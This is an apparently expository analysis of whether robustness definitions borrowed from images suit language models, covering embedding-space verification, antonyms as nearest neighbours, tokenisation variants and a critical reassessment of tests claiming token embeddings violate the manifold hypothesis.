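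As a bare set, the vocabulary is technically a manifold, but its dimension is zero. Each token has a neighbourhood that contains no other token, and a single point is what flat space of dimension zero looks like. The same is true of all texts of a given length. Such a manifold has no tangent directions, so any continuous path away from a word leaves the vocabulary immediately, and an on-manifold attack has nowhere to go. (A finite collection of photographs is also a set of isolated points, but further photographs can fill the gaps between them. A fixed vocabulary has no further words, though the existing ones may still be arranged along some smoother shape.)

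### Vectors that are not words

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, object that much of the research on language has simply adopted the definition of robustness for images. They compare two definitions. Let $x$ be a text of $l$ words with each word replaced by its embedding. Continuous robustness is the condition familiar from images, that the output $f$ stays the same throughout the perturbation ball $B_\varepsilon(x)$. Discrete robustness requires this only of the real texts in the ball,

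$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x) \cap \mathcal{E}(\mathcal{V})^l,$$

where $\mathcal{E}(\mathcal{V})$ is the set of embeddings of the words in the vocabulary.

A point chosen at random from the ball has probability zero of mapping back to a text, because the texts form a finite set of points, which has no volume. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska derive this from the fact that some vectors belong to no word, but the argument also needs the vocabulary to be finite. A guarantee over the ball is therefore almost entirely about inputs that nobody can type, so premise 4 fails.

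The photographs a computer can store take up no volume either, so volume can't be the whole objection. Text differs from photographs because rounding a vector close to "good" to the nearest valid input gives "good" again, while rounding an altered photograph still leaves it altered.

Despite this objection, a guarantee over the whole ball still covers the real words inside it, because they are some of its points. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska themselves prove that continuous robustness implies discrete robustness, though not the other way round. Some systems also accept vectors as input, so a vector between two words is a possible input for them. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can skip the lookup table, and many models that handle pictures turn them into vectors and feed these in alongside the token embeddings.

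For a system that accepts only typed text, a proof that the ball contains no errors also covers the texts in it, so a large certified radius establishes something about text. Low robust accuracy in embedding space may not, because an error found in the ball may not correspond to any text. The certified region may also leave out harmless synonyms. If a small patch of meaningless vectors near "good" changes the output, the region has to stop short of the patch, and synonyms farther away may fall outside it.

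### Four words in a plane

An example with invented two-dimensional embeddings shows both problems. The task is to tell praise from criticism in film reviews.

| Word | Embedding | Distance from "good" | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 0) | 0 | praise |
| great | (1.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | praise |
| bad | (0.8, −0.3) | 0.36 | criticism |
| decent | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.64 | praise |

A ball of radius 0.1 around "good" contains no other word, so Premise 2 holds there only because "good" has the same right answer as itself. The reach of this vocabulary is even smaller, at 0.07. The words are isolated points with no tangent directions, so the full distance between two words counts as distance from the tangent space, and Federer's formula gives a reach of half the distance between the two closest words.

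A ball of radius 0.2 also contains "great". Suppose a classifier outputs "praise" whenever the second coordinate is above −0.15. It classifies all four words correctly, but its decision boundary is only 0.15 from "good". At an ε of 0.2, it therefore fails the continuous test because its output changes at vectors such as (1, −0.16), which belong to no word. It passes the discrete test because the nearest word that changes its output is "bad", at a distance of 0.36, and the output should change for that word.

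Any ball around "good" that contains "decent" also contains "bad". If a verifier proves that a classifier outputs "praise" throughout a ball of radius 0.7, it has proved that the classifier misclassifies "bad". Only radii between 0.14 and 0.36 are useful, and a ball of that size adds just one synonym. Changing the distance measure does not help, because the words stay in the same order under the L-infinity norm, where the three distances are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and when ranked by the angles between the vectors.

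### How many sentences a ball contains

With real embeddings, the balls can be nearly as empty as the one of radius 0.1. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) measured the embedding gap, which is the mismatch between a region of embedding space and the sentences it is meant to represent. They used two tasks, recognising questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and recognising medical queries. An existing model turned each sentence into one vector, and a small classifier received 30 numbers per sentence.

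They drew a cube around each sentence of the target class and ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network gives the same answer throughout a region. They also altered the sentences automatically, with changes such as typing errors, missing words and different tenses, and counted how many altered sentences fell inside any of the cubes.

| ε of each cube | Robot questions: cubes proved | Robot questions: altered sentences inside | Medical queries: cubes proved | Medical queries: altered sentences inside |
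|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |

Together, the 989 small cubes around the medical queries contained 10 of the 11,209 altered sentences. The 97.86% figure alone would make the classifier look very safe. Cubes ten times as wide contained far more of the sentences, but the verifier could prove almost nothing about those cubes.

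Part of the failure comes from the verifier, which uses approximations and can miss a true guarantee. A more exact verifier succeeded on 1.79% of the wide cubes for the robot questions and 37.96% for the medical queries. The shape of the region also matters. The team proved more about boxes drawn around a sentence and its altered versions than about cubes of similar volume. Even so, we can't expect the guarantees to hold if the cubes are made larger.

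A larger region may also include sentences with a different correct answer. Casadio and colleagues used a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", and one rephrasing asked whether the listener takes pleasure in having a conversation with someone. That is no longer a question about being a robot. If its vector fell inside a verified region, the proof would guarantee a wrong answer. Nobody would notice the error from the geometry, because there is no general way to turn the region back into a list of sentences.

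### Opposites as neighbours

The position of "bad" in the invented example is realistic. Word embeddings usually depend on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words in similar contexts have related meanings. Opposites have related meanings and occur in similar contexts. Most sentences that call a film good would read just as naturally if they called it bad. Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016), in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, explain that this interchangeability makes it hard to tell antonyms from synonyms automatically.

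GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, has many such neighbours. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, list the five words nearest to "expensive", in order, as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". A region around "expensive" that reaches "costly" by the same measure also contains "cheaper". The nearest neighbour of "east" is "west". *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) reports that the words most similar to "small" include "tiny" and "little", but also "large" and "big", and words such as "very" that are neither synonyms nor antonyms.

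Larger tests found the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues trained standard word embeddings on 14.5 billion words and compared pairs of synonyms with pairs of antonyms. For a randomly chosen pair of each kind, the synonyms are closer together only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result was nearly the same for adjectives, nouns and verbs.

Newer embeddings have not removed the overlap. In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) studied five sets of embeddings, from the older word2vec and GloVe to two commercial models from OpenAI. In the sets for which he plots similarities, synonym pairs and antonym pairs have much the same distribution, and both differ from random pairs of the same words. Embedding distance therefore separates related words from unrelated ones, but that isn't enough for premise 3 when the right answer depends on which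 of two opposites a text contains.

The embeddings do contain the missing information, but distance is a poor way to extract it. In the invented example, the second coordinate alone separates "bad" from the three words of praise. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) shows that ordinary word embeddings contain enough information to distinguish synonyms from antonyms. Luisto found that a small neural network could tell synonym pairs from antonym pairs with 64% to 85% accuracy, depending on the embeddings, even for words outside its training data. A simple linear classifier did no better than chance.

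The inner layers of language models give a stronger signal. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, put pairs of words into short neutral sentences and trained a linear classifier to recognise the relation between them from the model's contextual representations. For Llama 3.1, the classifier recognised up to 98% of antonym pairs but at most 74% of synonym pairs. A network that uses such representations can thus treat opposites as opposites even if their vectors are close. The problem is the ball, which includes every direction equally.

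Opposites can sometimes be close together without causing a problem. A classifier that separates film reviews from recipes should give the same answer whether a text contains "good" or "bad", so a ball can reasonably include both versions. Whether a distance satisfies premise 3 depends on the task, and one general-purpose embedding cannot satisfy it for every task.

The same difficulty arises when a model embeds whole sentences. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that sentences and their negations have high cosine similarity, a measure based on the angle between two vectors that equals 1 when they point in the same direction. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence saying that more funding "may be available". The original has a similarity of 0.96 to a version with "may very well be available" and 0.98 to a negated version,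 so the harmless edit counts as the larger change. This is only one example, and the sentence is long, so a single negation has little weight in it.

### Counting edits instead

We can also measure a change by counting edits to the text itself, rather than using embeddings. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. It satisfies premise 4 better than a ball of vectors does, because a person could type every text within a given number of edits, but it does no better on premises 2 and 3.

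The table compares "the movie was good" with seven other texts, counting whole words. Most of them come from La Malfa and Kwiatkowska.

| Altered text | Word edits | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| the film was good | 1 | same |
| the movie was not good | 1 | reversed |
| the movie was bad | 1 | reversed |
| the film was nice | 2 | same |
| an enjoyable thriller | 4 | same |
| a bad film | 4 | reversed |
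| it is false that the movie is good | 5 | reversed |

No limit on the number of word edits works. One edit is enough to reverse the sentiment, so a classifier that gives the same answer to every text within one edit of the original is wrong about some of them. Yet even a limit of three edits excludes "an enjoyable thriller", which expresses much the same opinion as the original but shares no words with it. Counting letters instead of words doesn't solve the problem, because "the drug is now safe" and "the drug is not safe" differ by one letter.

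The wording of questions can vary even more. Casadio and colleagues want a chatbot to recognise every way of asking whether it is human. Their examples include "Are you a Robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?", which share only the word "a". Both belong to the same class, although a truthful chatbot would answer yes to the first and no to the second.

Edit distance and embedding distance also differ in which changes they make small. Many classifiers take texts of a fixed length and fill the empty places with a padding vector. Suppose this vector is (0, 0) in the example of the four words. Inserting "not" or "very" before "good" pushes "good" into the next place, which was empty, so the text changes by at least 1. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes it by only 0.36. In embedding space, "the movie was very good" is therefore farther from the original than "the movie was bad", although both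 are one edit away from it.

Guarantees over small balls do little to help networks handle edits of this kind, at least when the networks are small. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested networks on reviews containing a negation. The networks had been trained to give constant answers within 0.001 or 0.01 of each embedded text, in an embedding about 3.17 across. Simple fully connected networks got 39% and 42% right, compared with 40% without this training. Convolutional networks, which look at several neighbouring words at a time, improved from 38% to 50% and 47%. None of these results beats guessing, which would get 50% right because there are two possible answers. BERT, an early language model trained on large amounts of text, scored 79% on the same kind of test without any guarantee.

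One could allow only edits that preserve the meaning, for example by listing the permitted synonyms of each word. This would restore premise 2 by assumption, but the measure would depend on the quality of the list.

### One text, many token sequences

Even an unchanged text can occupy several positions in embedding space. The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, always splits a given string in the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows other splits. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the word "Tokens", which the tokeniser of the language model Llama 2 splits into "Tok" and "ens", although its vocabulary also allows "Tok", "en" and "s". There are 52 ways of splitting this word, and more than $10^{267}$ ways of splitting the paper's abstract.

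Each way of splitting a word into tokens gives a different sequence of embeddings. If each token has a vector of 4,096 numbers, "Tokens" is a point with 8,192 coordinates when split into two tokens and a point with 12,288 coordinates when split into three. These points lie in different spaces, so there is no straight-line distance between them, and no perturbation ball around one contains the other, however large ε is.

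This is the closest text comes to an imperceptible change. The string on the screen is identical, so no reader can object that the right answer is different, and premise 2 holds exactly. A robust model ought to give the same output for every split. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, call this property tokenisation invariance and write it as

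$$f(t_1) \approx f(t_2) \quad \text{for all } t_1, t_2 \in \mathcal{T}(x),$$

where $\mathcal{T}(x)$ is the set of all token sequences that spell the text $x$.

It is less clear whether premise 4 holds, because someone who types text into an ordinary system gets the tokeniser's standard split. However, Ghosh and Jyothi point out that developers sometimes alter a tokeniser after training to save space or to serve new languages. The model then receives familiar text split in unfamiliar ways. Geh and colleagues found that models also produce non-standard splits, mainly in code and in languages other than English, and more often as the generated text gets longer. For the rare word "Hypnopaturist", the language model Gemma assigned over 99% of the probability to a split that its own tokeniser would not use.

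Models cope with unusual splits of English text better than one might expect from training on standard splits alone. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) took three models that had been further trained to follow instructions and gave them 20 sets of test questions, split at random into smaller pieces than usual. On average, Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 87.7% and OLMo 2 73.1%. Splitting the text into single characters lowered these figures to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. Models without the instruction training tended to produce misspelt nonsense.

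An unusual split can even improve accuracy. Llama 3.1 normally receives long numbers in groups of three digits counted from the left. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do when they write thousands, its accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. A difference in output between two splits therefore isn't always a loss, so the standard split isn't always the best reference point.

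The results for English do not hold for other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi tested 27 languages on six tasks and found that random splits lowered performance on average by 23.7% for Llama 3.1, 11.4% for Qwen3 and 9.9% for Gemma 3. The loss for Llama 3.1 is about twice what Zheng and colleagues measured in English, though the two teams used different tests. Losses were greater in languages whose words the tokeniser normally cuts into many pieces. Additional training on varied splits made the models less sensitive to how words are split, and doing this training in English alone also improved robustness in the other languages.

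## Do token embeddings lie on a manifold?

The vectors in an embedding table are isolated points, but they might still lie on a smooth surface, as pins stuck in a globe lie on a sphere. Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius argued in *Topology of word embeddings* (2020) that words with several meanings prevent this, so they expected word vectors to lie on a pinched manifold, which is a manifold with some of its points glued together. Suppose the names of animals lie on one part of the surface and the names of sports equipment on another. "Bat" belongs in both places but has only one vector, so the two parts have to meet there. Each such meeting point is a singularity, like the crossing of a figure eight.

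In *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024), Robinson, Dey and Sweet estimated the dimension separately around each token in several models and concluded that the tokens apparently never lie on a manifold. They had no formal test, so they couldn't say how much of the variation in dimension was due to chance.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) supplied a test in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*. They point out that the earlier test by Fefferman and colleagues leaves key constants unspecified, so nobody can apply it.

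### Counting tokens in a ball

The new test uses the number of tokens $N(r)$ within a distance $r$ of a given token. If the tokens are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional surface, this number grows in proportion to $r^d$, so

$$\log N(r) = d \log r + \text{constant}.$$

The number of tokens in a ball, plotted against the ball's radius on logarithmic scales, is a straight line whose slope is the local dimension. If doubling the radius multiplies the number of tokens by eight, the slope is 3.

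For the token "#" in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, Robinson and colleagues find a slope of about 53. At that rate, doubling a ball's radius would multiply the number of tokens in it by $2^{53}$, or nine quadrillion, but the vocabulary has only 50,257 tokens. The slope therefore comes from a narrow range of radii. Between radii of 3.6 and 4.0, it means that the count grows about 270-fold.

On a manifold, the slope should stay the same as the ball grows, at least while the ball is small. Around the token "¢", it changes at a radius of about 3.9. Around "$", it changes at 3.8 and again at 4.0, where it becomes steeper. Since some bending is bound to occur by chance, the test attaches a p-value to each change, which is the probability of a change at least that large if the true slope were constant. Robinson and colleagues reject the manifold hypothesis at a token if the p-value is below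 0.001. ("¢" and "$" are only illustrations, and neither meets this limit.)

### A weaker hypothesis

They also test a hypothesis that permits some changes of slope. For example, a small ball centred on a long ribbon one centimetre wide contains a round patch of ribbon, whose area grows with the square of the ball's radius. Once the ball is much larger than the ribbon's width, it contains a length of ribbon, whose area grows only in proportion to the radius. The slope therefore falls from 2 to 1, although the ribbon has no irregularities.

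The ribbon is an example of a fibre bundle, a space $T$ with a smooth map $p$ onto a base $S$ of fewer dimensions. Here the base is the ribbon's centre line, and $p$ sends each point straight across to it. The points that $p$ sends to the same place form a fibre, in this case a short segment across the ribbon. Formally, the matrix of derivatives of $p$ must have rank $\dim S$ everywhere, so that a small step in $T$ can produce a step in any direction along the base. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the base might represent signal and the fibres noise.

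(Mathematicians call this a fibred manifold and usually require more of a fibre bundle, namely that all its fibres have the same shape. A disc mapped onto its diameter meets the condition above, but its fibres shrink to single points at the two ends.)

The test relies on a theorem about the volume of the part of $T$ inside a ball of radius $r$. For small radii,

$$\mathrm{vol}(B_r) = \begin{cases} O(r^{\dim T}) & \text{if } r \le \rho, \\ \mathrm{vol}(B_\rho) + O\big((r-\rho)^{\dim S}\big) & \text{if } r \ge \rho, \end{cases}$$

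where $O(\cdot)$ means "at most some constant times" and ρ is the radius at which the ball reaches the edge of the fibre. Because $S$ has fewer dimensions than $T$, Robinson and colleagues conclude that the slope can only fall as the radius grows. Any significant change of slope therefore counts against a manifold, but only a significant rise counts against a fibre bundle.

The theorem is not quite right as printed. When a ball has just outgrown the thickness of a flat slab with a two-dimensional base, its volume still grows in proportion to $r-\rho$, which is more than any fixed multiple of $(r-\rho)^2$ once $r-\rho$ is small enough. The slope also doesn't always keep falling. For a point near the edge of a wide sheet, it is 2 until the ball reaches the edge, then drops to about 1.64 and climbs back towards 2. These flaws probably matter little here, because an edge changes the slope by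 less than 1% on a 50-dimensional surface.

### How many tokens fail

Robinson and colleagues tested four models with public weights: GPT-2 and three with about seven billion parameters each. The table lists the rejections alongside the number expected by chance if every slope were constant and each token had one uncorrected test.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Expected by chance | p-value below 0.0001 | Expected by chance | Fibre bundle also rejected |
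|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 11 | 5 | 19 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 164,543 | 195 | 165 | 48 | 16 | 23 |

The abstract describes the hypothesis as "frequently rejected", but 195 rejections are only about one per 840 tokens. Robinson and colleagues say they corrected the p-values for the large number of tests. If so, chance would produce practically no rejections, and nearly all 195 would be real. Without that correction, chance alone could account for most of them.

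The p-values appear to be uncorrected. There are 147 between 0.0001 and 0.001, and uncorrected tests on 164,543 perfectly regular tokens would give about 148. Corrected p-values would be very unlikely to match that number so closely. All of the surplus is below 0.0001, where there are 48 p-values instead of about 16.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. If we apply it to each model at the 0.001 level, only one of the 195 rejections remains, for the token "clojure" (a programming language) in Llemma-7B. At the more usual 0.05 level, seven remain, with at least one in every model.

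Even one irregular token would in principle show that the embeddings don't lie on a manifold, because a manifold has to be regular at every point. But a p-value of one in a million is reliable only if the assumptions about errors in the slopes hold, and these errors are unlikely to be independent, because each ball contains all the smaller balls around the same token.

"Laughable" and "Thankfully" each appear twice in the list for GPT-2 with different p-values, so some tokens were apparently tested more than once, which would raise the number of rejections expected by chance. But chance probably doesn't explain all the rejections. Only 23 of the 195 changes of slope in the lists are rises, and nearly 100 would be if false alarms were as likely to be rises as falls. Falling slopes don't necessarily indicate singularities, though. They also occur when a ball grows past the densest part of the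 vocabulary and takes in fewer new tokens.

### Reach and density

A significant change of slope can indicate either a singularity or sharp curvature, and Robinson and colleagues define both as irregularities. The test assumes a value for the reach, and the law of constant slope holds only for balls that are small compared with it. Nobody knows the reach of an embedding table, so it has to be estimated from the same tokens that are being tested.

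A wrong estimate of the reach can make a smooth manifold fail the test. On a circle of radius 1, whose reach is also 1, the slope is 1 for very small balls, 1.10 for a ball of radius 1 and 1.84 for a ball of radius 1.8. Someone who thought the reach was much larger would see the slope rise and wrongly reject both the manifold and fibre bundle hypotheses.

The slopes for the three example GPT-2 tokens come from radii between about 3.6 and 4.0, because too few other tokens lie closer in. A bend at 3.9 is evidence against a surface with a reach well above 3.9, but it is not evidence for or against a surface with a reach of 2, which could curve back on itself between one token and the next. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its result, since some smooth curve passes through any finite set of points.

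Uneven density can also change the slope. Suppose that tokens lie along a straight line, with 100 per unit of length near the chosen token and 1,000 per unit beyond a distance of 1. The slope is 1 up to that distance and then jumps to 10, although the line is one-dimensional throughout. Density that rises smoothly but steeply has nearly the same effect. The theorem avoids this problem by considering only very small balls, in which the density is almost constant, but in practice the balls have to be large enough to contain a useful number of tokens. Robinson and colleagues themselves associate a high local dimension with a densely populated neighbourhood.

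### Dimension that varies

Robinson and colleagues have another argument, based on dimension, that doesn't depend on p-values. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but the estimated dimension of the token space varies widely from token to token. In GPT-2, the distribution of estimates has at least three distinct peaks. On a conference poster, they label three groups of tokens: one with numerals, months, days of the week and compass directions, one with single English words, and one made up mostly of word fragments. The numerals and dates form an isolated cluster of low dimension.

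This is better evidence against a single manifold than the counts of rejected tokens, because it concerns large groups of tokens rather than one in 840. It is consistent with a union of manifolds or a stratified space, since both allow the dimension to vary. In an early version of their paper, Robinson and colleagues describe boundaries within the token spaces of Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B where the dimension is much higher on one side than the other, which would fit a stratified space.

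How far to trust the estimates is another question. The same early version gives each model one dimension for small balls and one for large balls:

| Model | Dimension, small balls | Dimension, large balls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | over 1,000,000 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 135 | 2 |

The figure for Llemma-7B cannot be a dimension, because its token vectors have only 4,096 coordinates. A slope that steep occurs when many tokens are at almost the same distance, so that a tiny increase in the radius includes them all. This effect may also contribute to the other figures. At the other extreme, two coordinates seem too few to describe how the 50,254 tokens of Pythia-6.9B differ.

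Even if the slopes are not dimensions, they matter for robustness measures because they describe how quickly a perturbation ball fills with other tokens as ε grows. Raising ε by 10% multiplies the number of tokens in the ball by about 156 where the slope is 53, as it is around "#", but by less than 4 where the slope is 14. A single ε for the whole vocabulary is therefore a much stricter requirement for some tokens than for others. For images, one can at least argue that a 3% change in brightness is equally faint in any photograph.

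### Do the irregular tokens have several meanings?

Robinson and colleagues discuss the idea that singularities reflect multiple meanings. In the early version, they point out that "affect" and "monitor", which both fail the fibre bundle test, can be nouns or verbs. Adding an "l" to "aunder" makes "launder", which can refer to clothes or money. "Wins" can be a noun or a verb, and is also part of "winsome".

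These examples are weak evidence, because one can find a second use for almost any English word or fragment. A fair test would compare how many meanings the rejected tokens have with how many the tokens that passed have. The full lists also include many words with essentially one meaning, such as "Malaysian", "playground" and "psychotic", but leave out words with very many, such as "set" and "run".

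Comparing two of the models also counts against this explanation. Robinson and colleagues describe Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B as having identical vocabularies. If the meanings of words caused the irregularities, the two lists of rejected tokens should overlap, since a word like "monitor" has the same meanings in both vocabularies. Yet apart from a few Cyrillic tokens that the lists don't spell out, they share no tokens. Robinson and colleagues conclude that training affects each model's embeddings differently. That is possible, but the lists would also not overlap if they consisted largely of false positives.

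Some other patterns they report do not match their lists. They describe GPT-2's irregular tokens as ones that can only begin a word, but only 45 of the 68 fit that description. Such tokens are so common in the vocabulary that even this share may mean nothing. They describe Pythia's irregular tokens as nearly all word fragments or meaningless strings, but at least 30 of the 54 are whole words or names, including "Hebrew", "reasonable" and "chairman". They also write that fibre bundle rejections are more frequent at larger radii, but the lists contain 13 at smaller radii and 10 at larger ones.

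Robinson and colleagues' most vivid evidence is a picture of the neighbourhood of "ember" in Mistral-7B. "Ember" and "P" seem to be at the tips of sharp cusps, while ":" and "ly" seem to be at pinch points, like those between the sausages in a string. The poster gives "ly" as an example of a token with several meanings and labels nearby tokens as adverbial suffixes or other word parts. But the picture reduces 4,096 dimensions to three. A smooth curve can easily appear to have a cusp or cross itself when projected into fewer dimensions, so the picture can suggest where to look for singularities but can't confirm them.

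### Singularities in longer texts

Robinson and colleagues argue that context can't permanently remove any singularities in the token space, even though a reader can tell from the other words which kind of bat a sentence is about. The finite table of tokens has no singularities, so let $T$ now be the continuous space that the tokens supposedly sample. A text of $w$ tokens is a point in $T^w$, the space of all lists of $w$ points of $T$.

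The argument uses the lemma that if $X$ and $X \times Y$ are both manifolds, so is $Y$. Suppose that $T$ is not a manifold but texts of $w-1$ tokens form one. If texts of $w$ tokens also formed a manifold, the lemma with $X = T^{w-1}$ and $Y = T$ would imply that $T$ is a manifold, which is a contradiction. So at best, the singularities disappear at every other length.

The lemma is false as stated. R. H. Bing's dogbone space, constructed in the 1950s, is a counterexample. Bing took three-dimensional space and shrank each of infinitely many arcs to its own point. The arcs are so entangled that the result is not a manifold, yet its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. The proof by Robinson and colleagues assumes that the projection from $X \times Y$ to one factor is a smooth map of full rank, which does not follow from the product being a manifold.

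The lemma holds in a stronger form if we require smoothness. Token vectors lie in a flat space, so $T^w$ lies in a larger flat space. If $T^w$ is a smooth surface there, its tangent directions at any point split into those that change only the first token, those that change only the second, and so on. The number of directions of each kind must stay constant from point to point, so $T$ itself is smooth. Therefore, if $T$ is not smooth, $T^w$ is not smooth at any length, rather than only at every other length.

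For simple singularities, a purely topological argument gives the same answer. The product of a figure eight and a line consists of sheets that cross along a whole line, so the extra coordinate extends the crossing without removing it. An extra coordinate also doesn't remove a place where the dimension changes. Exotic spaces like Bing's are unlikely to be what anyone has in mind for token embeddings.

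Context may still help, because $T^w$ contains every possible sequence, and nearly all of them are gibberish. The sequences that make sense could form a smooth surface even though the space around them is full of singularities. For example, the two meanings of "bat" can meet in $T$ but stay apart among sensible texts, because the surrounding words distinguish them. Similarly, two roads that cross on a flat map may be separated by height, with one passing over the other on a bridge. Robinson and colleagues also caution that $T^w$ describes tokens embedded individually, not the vector that a model computes for a whole sequence, so their argument does not establish what the model's layers do with the context.

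### Do singularities reach the output?

They next give conditions under which the singularities carry over to the model's output. Let $d$ be the dimension of a manifold that contains $T$, which they call the bounding manifold, and let $\ell$ be the number of coordinates in each token vector. Someone gives the model a prompt of $w$ tokens and collects $m$ tokens of output. If

$$\frac{2wd}{\ell} < m \le w,$$

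then a generic transformer (the usual design of a language model) reproduces $T^w$ in its output by a topological embedding, a continuous one-to-one map whose inverse is also continuous. "Generic" means that exceptions are so rare that almost any slight change to the transformer would remove them.

The condition resembles a classical fact about curves. A closed curve drawn at random on paper usually crosses itself, but a loop of thread in a room almost never does, because the third dimension leaves room to avoid it. In general, a $k$-dimensional manifold needs more than $2k$ dimensions to make such crossings this unlikely. Here $k = wd$, and the output has $m\ell$ dimensions.

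For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the early version's figures imply that Mistral-7B ($d = 48$) needs at least 24 tokens of output to meet the condition, and Pythia-6.9B ($d = 135$) needs at least 66. The smallest version of GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 coordinates, narrowly fails the condition if $d = 389$, because it needs more than 1,013 tokens of output and the theorem allows no more than 1,000. With the large-ball figure of $d = 14$, 37 tokens would be enough. Whether this model meets the condition therefore depends on the radius at which one measures the slope.

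Robinson and colleagues use the median local dimension for $d$, which is not valid because the bounding manifold has to contain the entire token space. Its dimension must therefore be at least as high as the highest local dimension. If most of the points lie on a wire and the rest fill a ball, the median local dimension is 1, but a manifold containing both must have at least three dimensions.

Even if the theorem applies, it does not imply that the output is unstable. A topological embedding is continuous, so inputs that are close enough have outputs that are close. Doubling the size of a figure eight, for example, preserves the crossing and keeps neighbouring points close together. A singularity can likewise persist in the output without making the model more sensitive there. Instability would require the transformer to greatly magnify small differences, which it could do equally well near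 a regular token.

### Unstable answers as a prediction

In their abstract, Robinson and colleagues nevertheless expect that if two prompts mean the same thing and one contains an irregular token, the answer to that prompt will be less stable as a consequence. They cite many papers in which small changes of wording or layout had large effects on a model's output. But these findings do not isolate the effect of irregular tokens, and the paper includes no experiment in which a model answers a prompt. In the early version, they leave the effect of such tokens on the variability of responses to future work.

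Robinson and colleagues go further on the poster, writing that neither longer context windows nor fine-tuning resolves the instabilities, and they cite the theorem in support. Fine-tuning, which is additional training on a narrower task, selects a particular transformer by design, so a theorem about generic transformers may not cover the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning also adjusts the embedding table, it changes $T$ itself.

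They also suggest that irregularities may explain glitch tokens, which cause strange output because they rarely appeared in the model's training data. The best-known example in GPT-2's vocabulary, "SolidGoldMagikarp", is not among the 68 rejections. A token can pass the test without being regular, so this does not refute the idea, but one would expect a good explanation to cover the most famous case.

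A fairly simple direct check would be to replace irregular tokens with regular near-synonyms, such as "laughable" with "ridiculous", and measure how much the model's answers vary when other parts of the prompt change slightly. The two groups of tokens would have to be equally common in the training data, because a model may respond erratically to a rare word regardless of the shape of the space around it. Extending the geometric test to newer models with public weights should also be practical, because Robinson and colleagues needed about 12 hours per model on a desktop computer without a graphics processor, nearly all of it to calculate the distances between tokens.

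## Do language models' inner representations form manifolds?

The objections so far concern the vocabulary, but a language model uses its token embeddings only as a starting point. The strongest reply is that its inner layers compute with contextual representations, which may lie on a smooth surface even if the embeddings do not. Another text may well produce a vector between those of two existing texts, whereas no new word will fill the gap between two embeddings. For example, the word "film" gets a slightly different vector at the end of "a good film", "a fairly good film" and "a good enough film", and such variations have no obvious end.

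### Many vectors, but a countable number

An embedding table for 50,000 tokens contains 50,000 vectors. In an inner layer, the vector at the last position of a 20-token text can depend on all 20 tokens. There are $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, such texts, so there can be about that many vectors at that position.

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, considers the set of all vectors that any finite text can produce at a given layer. This set may be infinite, but it is countable, meaning that one can number its members. Start with the texts of one token, continue with those of two, and so on. Each length has finitely many texts, and each text produces finitely many vectors, so every vector gets a number sooner or later. No such list can contain all the points on a line. (A real model accepts texts only up to some maximum length, so its set is finite.)

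For this reason, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* concludes that the strict dimension of a language model's representations is zero at every layer. The Hausdorff dimension, the usual strict definition, depends on how cheaply small balls can cover a set. Cover the first vector with a ball of radius δ/2, the second with one of radius δ/4, and keep halving. For any power $s > 0$,

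$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \left(\frac{\delta}{2^n}\right)^s = \frac{\delta^s}{2^s - 1},$$

which shrinks to nothing as δ does. A set this cheap to cover for every positive $s$ has dimension zero.

This result also applies to photographs, although the paper treats it as specific to tokens. A computer can store only finitely many photographs of a given size, so they have dimension zero by the same standard. The fractions between 0 and 1 are also countable and have dimension zero, yet they come arbitrarily close to every point of the interval. In practice, the important property is how closely the vectors are spaced.

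Suppose that a text can continue in about 20 sensible ways at each token, and that the vectors spread evenly over a 20-dimensional surface. Texts of 20 tokens then give $20^{20}$ vectors, or 20 steps along each dimension, which is a coarse grid. Texts of 100 tokens give $20^5$, or 3.2 million, steps along each dimension, far more than the 256 brightness levels of a pixel. Nobody has shown that the vectors spread evenly, but there are enough possible texts for them to do so.

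### The dimension of a single text

Researchers have estimated the dimension of contextual representations either from all the vectors in a single text or from one vector per text across many texts. These two methods are easy to confuse.

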